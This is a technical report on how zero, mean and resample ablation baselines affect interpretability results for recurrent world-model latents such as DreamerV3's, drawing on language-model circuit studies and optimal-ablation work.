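# Zero, mean and resample ablation of world-model latents

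## World-model latents and what it means to ablate one

A world model is a neural network that predicts what an agent will observe next, and what reward it will get, from its past observations and actions. World models are used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act by trial and error. The agent can practise on simulated experience generated by the network, without putting a real robot at risk. Many of these networks compress the situation into a vector of numbers, called the latent state, and predict how that vector will change instead of predicting raw images from raw images.

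The latent state must hold most of the agent's information about its current situation, so it is a natural place to look for the reason the agent turned left. Researchers overwrite part of the latent state, let the agent act, and check whether it still turns left. Overwriting a part to remove the information it carries about the current input is called an *ablation*. The network can't run without some value in that part, so researchers have to choose a replacement, and their conclusion about the left turn can depend on which one they choose.

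The Dreamer agents are a good example because their latent splits into two parts with different functions. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, ran the third version, DreamerV3, on more than 150 tasks with a single configuration, and it learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human data. The newest version, Dreamer 4, replaces the recurrent network with a transformer, as *CausalDreamer* (2026) describes. But Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Dreamer*, still built a new agent on the recurrent design and called the framework widely used.

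### One step of a recurrent world model

The recurrent state-space model goes back to PlaNet, a 2018 agent that learned to control simulated robots from camera images. Its latent state combines a deterministic recurrent state *h*, which serves as memory, with a stochastic code *z*, which the model samples at every step. *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) found both parts crucial for good planning. A purely deterministic network can retain information for a long time, but it predicts only one future, and a planner easily exploits its mistakes. A purely stochastic network can represent several possible futures but struggles to retain information for more than a few steps.

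In DreamerV3 the equations are

$$
\begin{aligned}
h_t &= f(h_{t-1},\, z_{t-1},\, a_{t-1}) && \text{recurrent update}\\
z_t &\sim q(z_t \mid h_t,\, x_t) && \text{encoder (posterior)}\\
\hat z_t &\sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t) && \text{dynamics predictor (prior)}\\
\hat x_t &\sim p(\hat x_t \mid h_t,\, z_t) && \text{decoder}\\
\hat r_t &\sim p(\hat r_t \mid h_t,\, z_t) && \text{reward head}\\
\hat c_t &\sim p(\hat c_t \mid h_t,\, z_t) && \text{continue head}\\
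a_t &\sim \pi(a_t \mid h_t,\, z_t) && \text{actor}
\end{aligned}
$$

Here *x* is the observation, *a* the action, *r* the reward and *c* a flag for whether the episode continues. The sign ~ means "sampled from", and a hat marks a prediction. The critic, another network, takes the same pair (*h*, *z*) as input and estimates future reward.

The two parts look quite different as numbers. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, the earlier version of the DreamerV3 paper, gave the 200-million-parameter model 8,192 recurrent units, each of them a continuous value. The code *z* has been a vector of categorical variables since DreamerV2, which Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020), in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, introduced. Each variable picks one option from a fixed list, 64 options long in the 200-million-parameter model,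 and writes a 1 in that slot and 0 in the others. (Averages of such vectors behave oddly, which matters a good deal for mean ablation.)

Suppose the agent is in a maze. It passed a door two turns ago and now faces a blank wall. One step goes like this.

1. The recurrent update takes the previous *h*, the previous *z* and the last action and computes the new *h*. No new image has come in yet. If the latent still holds the door, that is because earlier steps passed it along.
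2. The encoder combines the new *h* with the camera image of the wall and outputs a probability for every option of every categorical variable. Sampling from these gives the posterior code *z*. The current image has no other way into the latent.
3. The dynamics predictor outputs its own probabilities for *z* from *h* alone, without the image. This is the prior, the model's guess at what the encoder was about to produce. Training needs it; acting does not.
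4. The actor reads *h* and *z* and samples an action, which goes back into step 1.

The decoder and the reward head take the same pair as input, but the acting loop doesn't use their outputs. The actor is a separate network from the decoder, with its own weights, so an edit to the latent can change the decoded picture without changing the action, or change the action without changing the picture. A picture decoded from an edited state therefore shows only how the edit affects the decoder.

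Overwriting *h* before the encoder runs also changes *z*, because the encoder uses *h* to compute *z*, whereas overwriting *h* afterwards leaves the original *z* in place. Editing *z* alone changes *h* at the next recurrent update, which takes *z* as input.

### Imagined rollouts, and which states each part learned from

Without the encoder, the same equations produce an imagined rollout. The model starts from a real latent state, the actor picks an action, the recurrent update computes the next *h*, and the dynamics predictor predicts the next *z* without an observation. DreamerV3 repeats this cycle for 15 steps, and the reward head, continue head and critic evaluate the resulting states.

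This gives two populations of latent states. Posterior states come from sequences in which the encoder had an observation at every step. Prior states come from rollouts in which it had none after the start. The parts of the agent do not all learn from the same population:

| Part | Learns from | Later runs on |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent update | Posterior codes from replayed real sequences | Posterior codes when acting, prior codes when imagining |
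| Dynamics predictor | Recurrent states built from posterior codes | Its own earlier samples, when imagining |
| Decoder, reward and continue heads | Posterior states | Mostly prior states, when imagining |
| Critic | Imagined states, plus replayed states at a lower weight | The same |
| Actor | Imagined states | Posterior states, when acting |

The world model learns by replaying stored experience. The decoder and heads have to reconstruct the observation, reward and continue flag from the posterior state, while another term in the loss pulls the prior towards the posterior. That term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

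$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} = \max\bigl(1,\; \mathrm{KL}[\,\mathrm{sg}(q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)) \,\|\, p(z_t \mid h_t)\,]\bigr)
$$

The operator sg blocks the training signal from flowing back into the encoder, so this term adjusts only the prior. A companion term with a tenth of the weight adjusts only the posterior. The max(1, ·) switches both terms off once the divergence falls below 1 nat, about 1.44 bits, so training allows a persistent gap between the codes the encoder produces and the codes the predictor predicts. Training also compares these codes only one step ahead. Hafner and colleagues pointed out in the PlaNet paper that this standard objective never sends a training signal through a chain of several predictions, although an imagined rollout is such a chain.

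The actor, by contrast, learns only on imagined trajectories, which start from latents inferred from replayed experience, as Morihira and colleagues restate the DreamerV3 recipe. It therefore receives a posterior code at the start of each rollout and prior codes for the rest. *Accelerating Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State-Space World Models* (2025) describes a related agent that likewise uses posterior codes while the world model trains and only prior codes in imagination. When the agent acts in the real environment, every code is a posterior one. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, notes that the same policy is used in both settings although the state distributions differ.

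A latent is on-distribution for a network if it resembles the states that network was trained on, both in each part and in how the parts combine. Whether a latent qualifies therefore depends on which network and which states are considered. Strictly, even an unedited posterior state is slightly off-distribution for the actor, which trains mostly on imagined states. The actor evidently works well enough on such states, since DreamerV3 works on 150 tasks. But an edited state might look normal compared with posterior states and strange compared with states from the tenth step of imagination, or the reverse.

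The claim is meaningful only relative to a specific reference set, such as "posterior states from 500 episodes of the final policy" or "imagined states at depth 10". "States from training" is too vague, even for posterior states. DreamerV3's replay buffer holds up to five million steps, many of them collected by earlier, worse versions of the policy in states the final agent may never reach. The buffer also stores latents, which can be out of date because the training loop refreshes them only when it replays that part of the data. A reference set should therefore come from running the final network on the recorded observations.

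Asking whether a code is possible doesn't help either, because the encoder and dynamics predictor both mix 1% of a uniform distribution into their probabilities. With 64 options, each option therefore has a probability of at least about 0.00016. Every combination of codes can in principle occur, including combinations that no training run produced.

### Agents that read the latent and agents that plan with it

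A trained Dreamer does not look ahead when it acts. Hafner and colleagues sample each action directly from the actor and use imagined trajectories only during training. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, calls this background planning. It is the easy case for ablation because the actor, a small network, turns the edited latent into an action in one pass.

PlaNet has no actor. At each step it samples many candidate action sequences, unrolls the world model along each one, adds up the predicted rewards, and refits its sampling distribution to the best candidates. After several rounds it takes the first action of the resulting plan, observes what happens, and starts over. TD-MPC2, a more recent agent for continuous control from Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, also plans at every step. It scores a candidate sequence of length *H* by

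$$
\sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \gamma^k R(z_{t+k}, a_{t+k}) + \gamma^H Q(z_{t+H}, a_{t+H}), \qquad z_{t+k+1} = d(z_{t+k}, a_{t+k})
$$

where *R* predicts reward, *Q* estimates everything that comes after the horizon, *d* is the dynamics network and γ discounts later rewards. A small policy network proposes some of the candidates but does not have the last word.

In such an agent, every candidate plan starts from the edited latent and passes through the dynamics network several times before it is scored. If the action changes, the missing information may have mattered. Alternatively, the dynamics network may have made bad predictions from a state unlike any it was trained on, and the planner may have chosen the plan whose bad predictions scored highest. A Dreamer actor can also respond badly to an unfamiliar state, but the planner has hundreds of chances to go wrong instead of one.

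Agents also differ in what they carry from one step to the next. TD-MPC2 encodes the current observation with no recurrent state, so an edit to its latent does not carry over to the next latent. However, it starts each search from the previous plan, shifted by one step. An edited decision therefore starts from a plan made before the edit, and the next, unedited decision starts from the edited one's plan. PlaNet restarts its search from scratch after each observation but carries *h* forward. An experimenter needs to know whether the plan or the recurrent state carries over before calling an effect "immediate" or "lasting".

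### Patching, ablation and the value that fills the gap

The vocabulary for these edits comes from work on language models. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines activation patching as overwriting some of a network's internal values during one run with values saved from a run on a different input. In its example, a language model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter saves the internal values from a run on "The Louvre is in", writes some of them into the Colosseum run, and checks whether the answer moves towards "Paris". If it does, the overwritten values carry information about which landmark the prompt names. For world models, this report calls the state that supplies the value the donor and the state that receives it the recipient.

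Researchers have begun to patch world models in this way. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RolloutFaith*, replace the scores from which DreamerV3 samples its prior code with scores computed from the real observation, and leave the recurrent state alone. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) adds a correction vector, once, to a recurrent state of 192 numbers and lets the model run on for 12 steps. Both try to install information. An ablation tries to take it out, and the value written in place of the original is its baseline. There are three common ones:

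- *Zero ablation* writes zeros.
- *Mean ablation* writes the component's average over a reference set of states.
- *Resample ablation* writes the value the component had in another, randomly drawn situation.

A swap is an interchange intervention if the experimenter picks a donor that differs from the recipient in one specified respect and predicts how behaviour should change as a result. Heimersheim and Nanda list "interchange intervention" and "resample ablation" as synonyms for patching, but it is useful to distinguish them because researchers use random and chosen donors to answer different questions. "Ablation" also has an older, unrelated meaning. For their ablations of DreamerV3, Hafner and colleagues trained new agents without one ingredient of the method, such as the reconstruction signal, rather than editing latents.

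A made-up example shows how much the baseline can matter. Suppose one unit of *h* tracks the distance to the nearest door, and the actor reaches for the handle whenever the unit's value is below 1.5. The value is now 6, and the agent keeps walking. In a reference set of four other moments, the unit's values were 1, 2, 5 and 8.

Zero ablation sets the unit to 0, and the agent reaches for a handle that isn't there. Mean ablation sets it to 4, and the agent keeps walking as before. Resample ablation sets it to one of the four recorded values, so the agent reaches for the handle in one draw out of four and otherwise keeps walking. A researcher who ran only zero ablation would report that the unit controls the action, while one who ran only mean ablation would report that it does nothing. Mean ablation misses the actor's real dependence on the unit. Zero ablation detects it, but with a value that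 doesn't appear in the reference set.

Choosing a baseline is harder for a real latent, which has thousands of units that have to fit together. A recurrent state from another corridor is valid on its own, but combining it with a code *z* that encodes the present blank wall produces a hybrid state, whose halves come from different situations and may never have occurred together in training. Any ablation of a world model therefore raises two questions. The first is which baseline keeps the edited latent on-distribution, for a stated reference set and for the network that takes it as input. The second is how the choice of baseline changes the explanation of the agent's action, as it did in the door example.

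## What zero, mean and resample ablation test in language models

Researchers who study language models have argued since 2022 about which baseline to use in ablation. They perform the same operation on transformers rather than recurrent world models.

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between token positions, and an MLP block, which processes each position separately. Researchers usually overwrite a head, an MLP block or a single neuron inside a block.

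Write *A*(*x*) for the value of component *A* when the network runs on input *x*, and *M*(*x*, *a*) for the network's output on *x* when the experimenter sets *A* to *a*. The three ablations are then

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{zero:}\quad & M(x,\,0)\\
\text{mean:}\quad & M\bigl(x,\ \mathbb{E}_{X'\sim D}[A(X')]\bigr)\\
\text{resample:}\quad & M\bigl(x,\ A(X')\bigr), \quad X'\sim D \text{ drawn independently of } x
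\end{aligned}
$$

*D* is a reference distribution of inputs, which corresponds to the four recorded moments in the door example. The network computes everything before *A* from *x* as usual, then computes everything after *A* using the new value.

### The case against zeros and means

Heimersheim and Nanda point out that an activation of zero has no special meaning to a network, even though writing zeros looks like switching a component off. They call the mean slightly more principled for that reason. Causal scrubbing, a 2022 method, tests an explanation of a network's behaviour by resampling every component that the explanation treats as unimportant. If the explanation is right, performance should hardly change. The method's developers rejected using zeros or means for this test for three reasons.

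Zero and the mean can both lie far from anything the component ever outputs. Suppose a component outputs two numbers, and its outputs over many inputs form a ring when plotted. The mean lies in the empty middle of the ring, and zero could be anywhere. Training never shaped how later layers respond to such values, so their response is arbitrary. Networks trained with dropout are a partial exception, because dropout sets random parts of the network to zero during training and the other parts learn to compensate. However, researchers rarely know how a given network compensates. Resample ablation always uses a value that the component has produced.

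Accidental responses can also distort measured performance in either direction. Suppose a network's numerical predictions happen to rise whenever an irrelevant component is set to its mean. Mean ablation then increases the error on data where the network already guesses too high, which makes the component look important, but reduces the error where the network guesses too low, which makes the component seem to hurt performance. Random donors avoid this because they supply only values at which the component is irrelevant.

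The last objection is that a constant removes variation the network may depend on. The developers' example is a network with three modules that normally computes its output from modules 1 and 2. It was trained with dropout, so it learned to use module 3 when dropout sets module 2 to zero, and it then does almost as well. With made-up numbers, suppose module 1 contributes 4 and module 2 contributes 6 on some input, for a correct output of 10. Module 3 contributes 5 if module 2 is at zero and nothing otherwise. Module 2's values average zero over the dataset.

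- Zero ablation of module 2 brings in the backup, and the output is 4 + 5 = 9. Mean ablation does the same, because the mean is zero. Module 2 seems to have done almost nothing.
- Resample ablation writes in module 2's value from another input, say −6. The backup stays silent, since module 2 isn't at zero, and the output is 4 − 6 = −2. Module 2 seems to matter a great deal.

In the intact network, module 2 supplied 6 of the 10, so resampling better describes how the network reached its answer. Zero ablation correctly shows whether the network could work without module 2, which is a different question.

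The developers called their example somewhat unrealistic, but backups turned out to be common. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family, trained without any form of dropout, as it completed 1,209 factual prompts. When they ablated an attention layer that was raising the score of the model's answer, a later attention layer often raised it more than before. Some late MLP blocks, which normally lower the top answer's score, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the score the answer had lost.

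Those experiments used resample ablation. In the three-module example, resampling keeps the backup inactive because the backup responds only to an exact zero. Chinchilla's backups evidently respond to something else, which McGrath and colleagues did not identify. So resampling doesn't reliably detect a component that has a backup.

Ablating several components together seems to help more than changing the baseline. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses joint ablation to find backup heads in GPT-2 small and compares it with ranking heads by ablating them one at a time, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One-at-a-time ablation scored 0.603 with zeros, 0.753 with means, 0.691 with resampled values and 0.699 with random noise of matching mean and spread. Joint ablation scored between 0.941 and 0.974 with all four baselines. Changing the baseline shifted the one-at-a-time score by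 at most 0.15, while switching to joint ablation raised the score by more than that under every baseline.

### Averaging activations and averaging effects

Mean and resample ablation can look like two routes to the same thing, since both rely on the component's ordinary values over a reference set. McGrath and colleagues explained why they differ. Mean ablation averages the activations and runs the network once on the result. Resample ablation, done properly, runs the network on many donors and averages the effects:

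$$
\text{mean: } M\bigl(x,\ \mathbb{E}[A(X')]\bigr) \qquad\qquad \text{resample: } \mathbb{E}\bigl[M(x,\ A(X'))\bigr]
$$

The two agree if the output is a linear function of *A* and generally disagree otherwise. In the door example, the agent never reached for the handle with the average value, but it did with one donor in four.

The right-hand expression is an average over the whole reference distribution, so a single donor gives a noisy estimate. McGrath and colleagues used donor values from 15 other prompts for each ablation. The effects varied widely between donors, but on average the ablated layer's direct contribution to the answer fell to about zero. They still judged resampling the most principled of the usual options, because every value it inserts occurs naturally and the experimenter can choose a reference distribution that holds nuisance properties of the input constant.

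A common complaint about resampling is that a donor's value carries the donor's own information, which pushes the network towards the donor's answer. In the Colosseum example, an experimenter who wanted only to remove the landmark has replaced it with the Louvre. Using more donors stops the average output from favouring one particular wrong answer, but each run still contains some wrong landmark, and an error measure that scores runs separately includes the effect of each one.

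### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, named the two effects an ablation can have. *Deletion* removes true information that the component carried about the input, while *spoofing* inserts false information. A spoofed network may treat the input as if it were a different one, or the new value may contradict the information in other components, so that the network processes a combination that never arose in training.

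The paper's smallest example has two inputs, two labels, and a classifier that depends entirely on one component. The classifier gives label 1 with certainty on input *x* and label 2 with certainty on *x′*. If an ablation only deleted information, a sensible network would give each label a probability of one half. The loss, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original output, would be log 2, about 0.69. (The paper prints log 0.5, which has the wrong sign.) If the ablation instead copies the component's value from *x′* into the run on *x*, the classifier gives the wrong label with certainty and the loss is infinite. If the value comes from a randomly chosen input, that input is the wrong one half the time, so the average loss is infinite too.

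Every value in that example is natural. An ablation can still spoof when both the donor value and the whole edited state are on-distribution. This is a problem for the causal scrubbing argument, which favored resampling mainly because resampled values are natural.

Li and Janson call an ablation *total* if the replacement value is statistically independent of the input, as zeros, means and randomly resampled values are. An ablation is *partial* if the replacement still depends on the input. Adding random noise to the original value is partial because some of the signal survives. Taking the replacement from a donor prompt made by changing a few words of the original is also partial, because the two prompts share everything else.

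They then measure damage by the ablation loss gap, the average loss of the ablated network's output relative to the intact network's output. For a constant baseline *a* it is

$$
g(a) = \mathbb{E}_{X\sim D}\; \mathcal{L}\bigl(M(X, a),\ M(X)\bigr)
$$

With Kullback–Leibler divergence as the loss, the intact network scores exactly zero. Every total ablation deletes all the information that *A* carries about the input. If two total ablations produce different gaps, the extra damage must therefore come from spoofing. *Optimal ablation* looks for the constant that does the least damage:

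$$
a^* = \arg\min_a\, g(a), \qquad \Delta_{\text{opt}} = g(a^*)
$$

No total ablation can have a smaller gap than this one, and the proof is short. Let *B* be the replacement value, which may be random but is independent of the input. Because of that independence, the experimenter can fix *B* at some value *b*, average over all inputs to get *g*(*b*), and then average over the possible values of *B*:

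$$
\Delta_B = \mathbb{E}_B\bigl[g(B)\bigr] \;\ge\; g(a^*) = \Delta_{\text{opt}}
$$

The inequality holds because an average can't be smaller than the smallest value in it. The inequality also covers zero and mean ablation, since a constant is a random variable that always takes the same value. The argument fails for partial ablation because each value *b* then occurs only with certain inputs, so the average over inputs for that *b* is no longer *g*(*b*).

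No formula gives *a\** for a real network, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

### How much of the damage is spoofing

Li and Janson tested the idea on indirect object identification, a task that Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022. Each prompt names two people, such as Mary and John, and ends just before naming the person Mary gives something to. GPT-2 small correctly predicts "John" as the next word. Li and Janson ablated each of the model's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks in turn, using six baselines. Two of the baselines use counterfactual donors, which are the same sentences with the names replaced at random.

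| Baseline | Optimal gap as a share of this gap, median component | Rank correlation with the counterfactual gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over counterfactual donors | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |
| Single counterfactual donor | 88.9% | 1 |

For the median component, about 89% of the damage from zeros, 67% of the damage from means and 82% of the damage from resampling is avoidable, which Li and Janson define as spoofing. The right-hand column shows whether each baseline ranks the components in the same order as the counterfactual donors do. Li and Janson regard those donors as the best of the older methods because a donor that shares most of its words with the recipient is unlikely to contradict it. The ranking from zeros differs most from the counterfactual ranking, so zeros distort which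 components look important as well as how important they look.

By this measure, resampling does more harm than mean ablation, although its values are more natural. This might be expected if the output is linear in *A* and the loss is squared error. Mean ablation then adds the variance of the component's contribution to the output to the loss. Resampling adds exactly twice that, because the original value and the donor's value both vary around the mean. The figures for the median component, 33.0% and 17.7%, suggest a ratio of about 1.9. This is close to 2, but that may be a coincidence, because Li and Janson used a different loss and GPT-2 is not linear.

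Li and Janson show that the mean is also the optimal constant when later layers respond linearly to the component, so mean ablation is a good choice where the response is roughly linear. They add that this is rare, and that the mean can be arbitrarily bad elsewhere.

Li and Janson also doubt that it is useful to criticize internal edits as "out of distribution". The value of one neuron can usually be computed almost exactly from the other neurons in its layer, so nearly any edit to a single component creates a combination that the network would never produce by itself, however natural the donor value. They would rather ask whether the edit passes misleading information to later layers, because an unnatural value does no harm if those layers process it just like the original.

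Optimal ablation also has weaknesses. A component that always carries strong and exact information may have no neutral value, so even the best constant spoofs. The fitted constant might also activate mechanisms that the network doesn't normally use for the task. Li and Janson think this is unlikely for complex tasks because dormant mechanisms would waste capacity, but McGrath and colleagues had already found such mechanisms in a larger model, and Wang and colleagues had found backup heads in GPT-2 small on this same task. In the three-module example, the optimal constant is zero or close to it because zero activates the backup, so optimal ablation would make module 2 look as if it hardly matters.

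Li and Janson could accept that result, since they wanted to know how well the network could have performed without the component. Causal scrubbing was developed to test whether a proposed explanation describes what the network does. Module 2 is dispensable, but it is also the source of the answer. A researcher who reports only that it is "unimportant" hasn't said whether they tested if the network could do without it or if the network uses it.

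### When the ablation defines the task

Much of the disagreement in this period was about circuits. A circuit is a small set of components and connections that researchers propose is responsible for some behaviour of a network. They usually test it by ablating everything outside the circuit and checking whether the behaviour survives. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared the methods of seven earlier circuit studies, found that no two were the same, and then retested published circuits under several methods.

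Their main case was Wang and colleagues' circuit for the indirect-object task. The score, called faithfulness, starts from the difference between the logits of the right name and the wrong name, where a logit is the raw score a network gives a word before it computes probabilities:

$$
\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{logit difference with everything outside the circuit ablated}}{\text{logit difference of the full network}} \times 100\%
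$$

Wang and colleagues reported a score of 87%, using means over prompts with three different names. The score was systematically lower when Miller and colleagues resampled from three-name prompts, and higher when they ablated individual connections instead of whole components. One version, which they thought best matched the original hypothesis, had a median score well over 100%, meaning that the circuit alone preferred the right name more strongly than the whole network did. Scores also rose with the number of prompts used to compute the mean.

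The circuit's results also varied widely around the average. On some individual prompts, it recovered tens of thousands of per cent of the logit difference. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

Miller and colleagues showed that whether a connection belongs in a circuit can depend on the ablation method. They used a network whose workings they knew exactly, because a tool called Tracr had compiled a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. At each position in a string, the program outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. The only useful information one of the network's connections carries is the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Resampling that connection therefore replaces the position information with an identical copy, so the output doesn't change and the connection is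 left out of the circuit. Zero ablation removes the information and breaks the program, so the connection has to stay in.

Earlier researchers had scored three automatic circuit-finding methods against the circuit required under zero ablation, although all three methods used resampling or an approximation to it. None recovered that circuit fully. Miller and colleagues used versions of the methods adapted to work on connections and scored them against the circuit required under resampling. All three got perfect scores.

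Mean and resample ablation delete only what varies across the reference distribution, while zero ablation also deletes what is constant across it. Miller and colleagues concluded that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology". For the indirect-object case, they recommended zeros for finding the mechanism that decides a name should come next, and means over sentences that all call for a name for finding the mechanism that picks the right one. Zeros also suit anyone who wants to rebuild a behaviour from scratch, since means and resampled values already supply the shared context.

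Similarly, if every episode in the reference set takes place in the same maze, an agent's average recurrent state still encodes the maze's layout, so mean ablation removes only information about the agent's situation within it.

This reply explains well why zero ablation differs from the other two methods, but not why mean and resample ablation give different results from each other. If the means and the resampled values come from the same reference distribution, both methods keep the same constants, so the network has the same task under each. The difference in results must then come from spoofing, or from the difference between averaging activations and averaging effects.

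Heimersheim and Nanda prefer instead to choose the donor prompt, which lets the experimenter decide what varies. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that distinguish the two people. It misses components that represent only that the subject is a political leader, or that the answer is a country, because both prompts share those features. A different pair would find those components, so an experimenter has to report the pair along with the result.

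### Where practice stands in 2026

Researchers haven't settled on one baseline. For testing circuits, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses means over a dataset, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses resampling, and *Circuit Condensation* (2026) uses a chosen donor for every circuit. The software library *reward-lens* (2026), which analyses models that score text by human preference, also defaults to a chosen donor. Preference data supply this donor because each preferred answer comes with a rejected one. The library reserves zero ablation for cases with no such pair. Users are told that zero ablation is out-of-distribution by construction and that they should read the result alongside a separate check for divergence.

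Since 2024, more researchers have run a second baseline and published the comparison. The largest such comparison in this report is from Li and Subramani's *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which studied five models of up to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, from addition to school science questions. They tested whether the same components recur across examples of a task, and whether a task's circuit is specific to that task. Their main experiments used zero ablation, but they repeated the ablations with means because zero is an arbitrary activation value.

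In the table, necessity is the extra accuracy lost by ablating the circuit instead of a random set of the same size, divided by the intact model's accuracy. The specificity gap, in percentage points, is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is ablated minus the average loss from ablating the other tasks' circuits. EAP-IG and RelP are fast methods for estimating which components belong in a circuit.

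| Circuit made of | Found with | Necessity: zeros | Necessity: means | Specificity gap: zeros | Specificity gap: means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons | RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

The conclusions are the same under zero and mean ablation. With both, circuits of neurons are clearly specific to their task, while circuits of heads and MLP blocks are barely specific. Across pairs of tasks, the accuracy drops under the two ablations correlate at 0.97 for heads and MLP blocks, and at 0.86 and 0.80 for neurons. Individual figures differ more. In one Llama model, for example, the necessity of the RelP neuron circuits is 0.49 under zero ablation and 0.36 under mean ablation.

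Li and Subramani always compare one ablation with another of the same kind. This probably helps, because some of the generic damage from a poor baseline cancels out, which doesn't happen when only a raw accuracy drop is measured. They didn't repeat the tests with resampling, the baseline that the causal scrubbing argument supports.

The effect of the choice of ablation varies widely across other recent comparisons. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated five attention heads in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Performance on grade-school maths problems fell by 40.6 points with zeros and 36.3 with means, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. In *Circuit Condensation*, switching from chosen donors to means left the circuits for completing Python documentation in two models with an accuracy of 0.00, while the circuit in a third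 model still scored 0.92.

Two conditions seem to account for much of this variation. One is how far the component's mean lies from zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ran zero and mean ablation on seven model families and correlated the resulting drops in grammatical accuracy. In five of them the correlation was between 0.988 and 0.999. Mean activations in those five were around a ten-thousandth or less, so the two ablations substituted almost the same values. The correlation was 0.766 for Gemma and 0.541 for GPT-2, whose mean activations are often well away from zero. Li and Janson's comparison and Miller and colleagues' main case both used GPT-2 small, so their warnings about zero ablation may be too strong for many newer models. However, a near-zero mean does not bring the results of resample ablation any closer to those of the other two.

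The other condition is how much of the network the experimenter overwrites. The maths experiment replaced five heads, while a circuit test replaces everything outside the circuit. *Circuit Condensation* reports a pattern consistent with sensitivity growing as more connections are ablated. Small errors from many unnatural values can add up, and fewer intact components remain to correct them.

Neither condition is safe to assume in a world model. The entries of each categorical variable in *z* always sum to 1, so the variable's mean is never a vector of zeros. Overwriting all of *h* replaces one of the actor's two inputs, which is closer to a circuit test than to removing five heads. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) is a better template for such experiments. Its "operator audit" holds the set of heads fixed, measures their effect under removal and under patching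 in two directions, and reports how much the effect depends on the replacement.

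## Building a zero, mean or resampled value for each part of the latent

"Write zeros there" is enough instruction for ablating an attention head, but a world model needs more detail because its recurrent state *h* and stochastic code *z* accept different kinds of numbers. *z* also takes several forms between the encoder and the actor, so the same baseline can give an ordinary state at one point and an impossible one a line of code later.

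### Baselines for the stochastic code

In DreamerV2, *z* has 32 categorical variables with 32 options each. *DreamingV2* (2022), an agent that learns without reconstructing images, keeps this format, and XuanCe, an open-source reinforcement-learning library, uses it by default in its version of DreamerV3. A valid code is a grid of 32 rows and 32 columns in which each row contains a single 1 and 31 zeros.

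Zeros break it in every row, and the later layers never received an empty row in training.

The mean also breaks the rule, except in rows that never vary. If one variable distinguishes doors from walls, and the reference set has 3 doors and 7 walls, the variable's mean row holds 0.3 and 0.7, which sampling never produces. A resampled code comes from a real state, so it is valid by itself, but it may not fit the *h* that the recipient keeps.

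The lengths of the three vectors show how different they are. If every variable uses its 32 options equally often across the reference set:

- A real code contains 32 ones, so its length is √32, about 5.66.
- The mean contains 1,024 entries of 1/32, so its length is √(1,024 × (1/32)²) = 1.
- The zero vector has length 0.

Averaging shortens any vector that varies. For a latent component *v*,

$$
\lVert \mathbb{E}[v] \rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert v \rVert^2 - \mathbb{E}\lVert v - \mathbb{E}[v] \rVert^2
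$$

Here that is 1 = 32 − 31. The more the code varies over the reference set, the shorter its mean. If each variable uses only two of its options, equally often, the mean has length 4. If one option accounts for 90% of the states and the other 31 share the rest equally, it has length 5.09. A mean code can therefore be close to a real one or very far from it, so an experimenter should compute its length.

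Resampling moves the code further than mean ablation does. If the options are used equally often, the squared distance from a real code to the mean is 31, while the average squared distance between two independently drawn codes is 62. The same factor of two separated resampling from mean ablation in the linear case for language models. Although the resampled code is further from the original, it has the form of a real code, and the mean does not.

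The layer that reads *z* multiplies it by a matrix of weights. For a real code, the product is the sum of 32 columns of the matrix, one for each variable. For the mean, it is a weighted sum of all 1,024 columns, which equals the average product over the reference set. For zeros, the product is zero, so only *h* contributes.

Zeroing *z* can also amplify the contribution from *h*, because the next operation is a normalisation. Hafner and colleagues use RMSNorm in DreamerV3, which rescales a layer's output to a standard size. Suppose *h* contributes a vector of length 3 to the sum and *z* contributes one of length 4 at right angles to it. The sum has length 5, and if the normalisation brings it to length 1, the part from *h* has length 0.6. Zeroing *z* leaves only the part from *h*, which the normalisation stretches to length 1, two-thirds longer than before. Mean ablation can have the same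 effect to a lesser degree if the columns for different options largely cancel when averaged.

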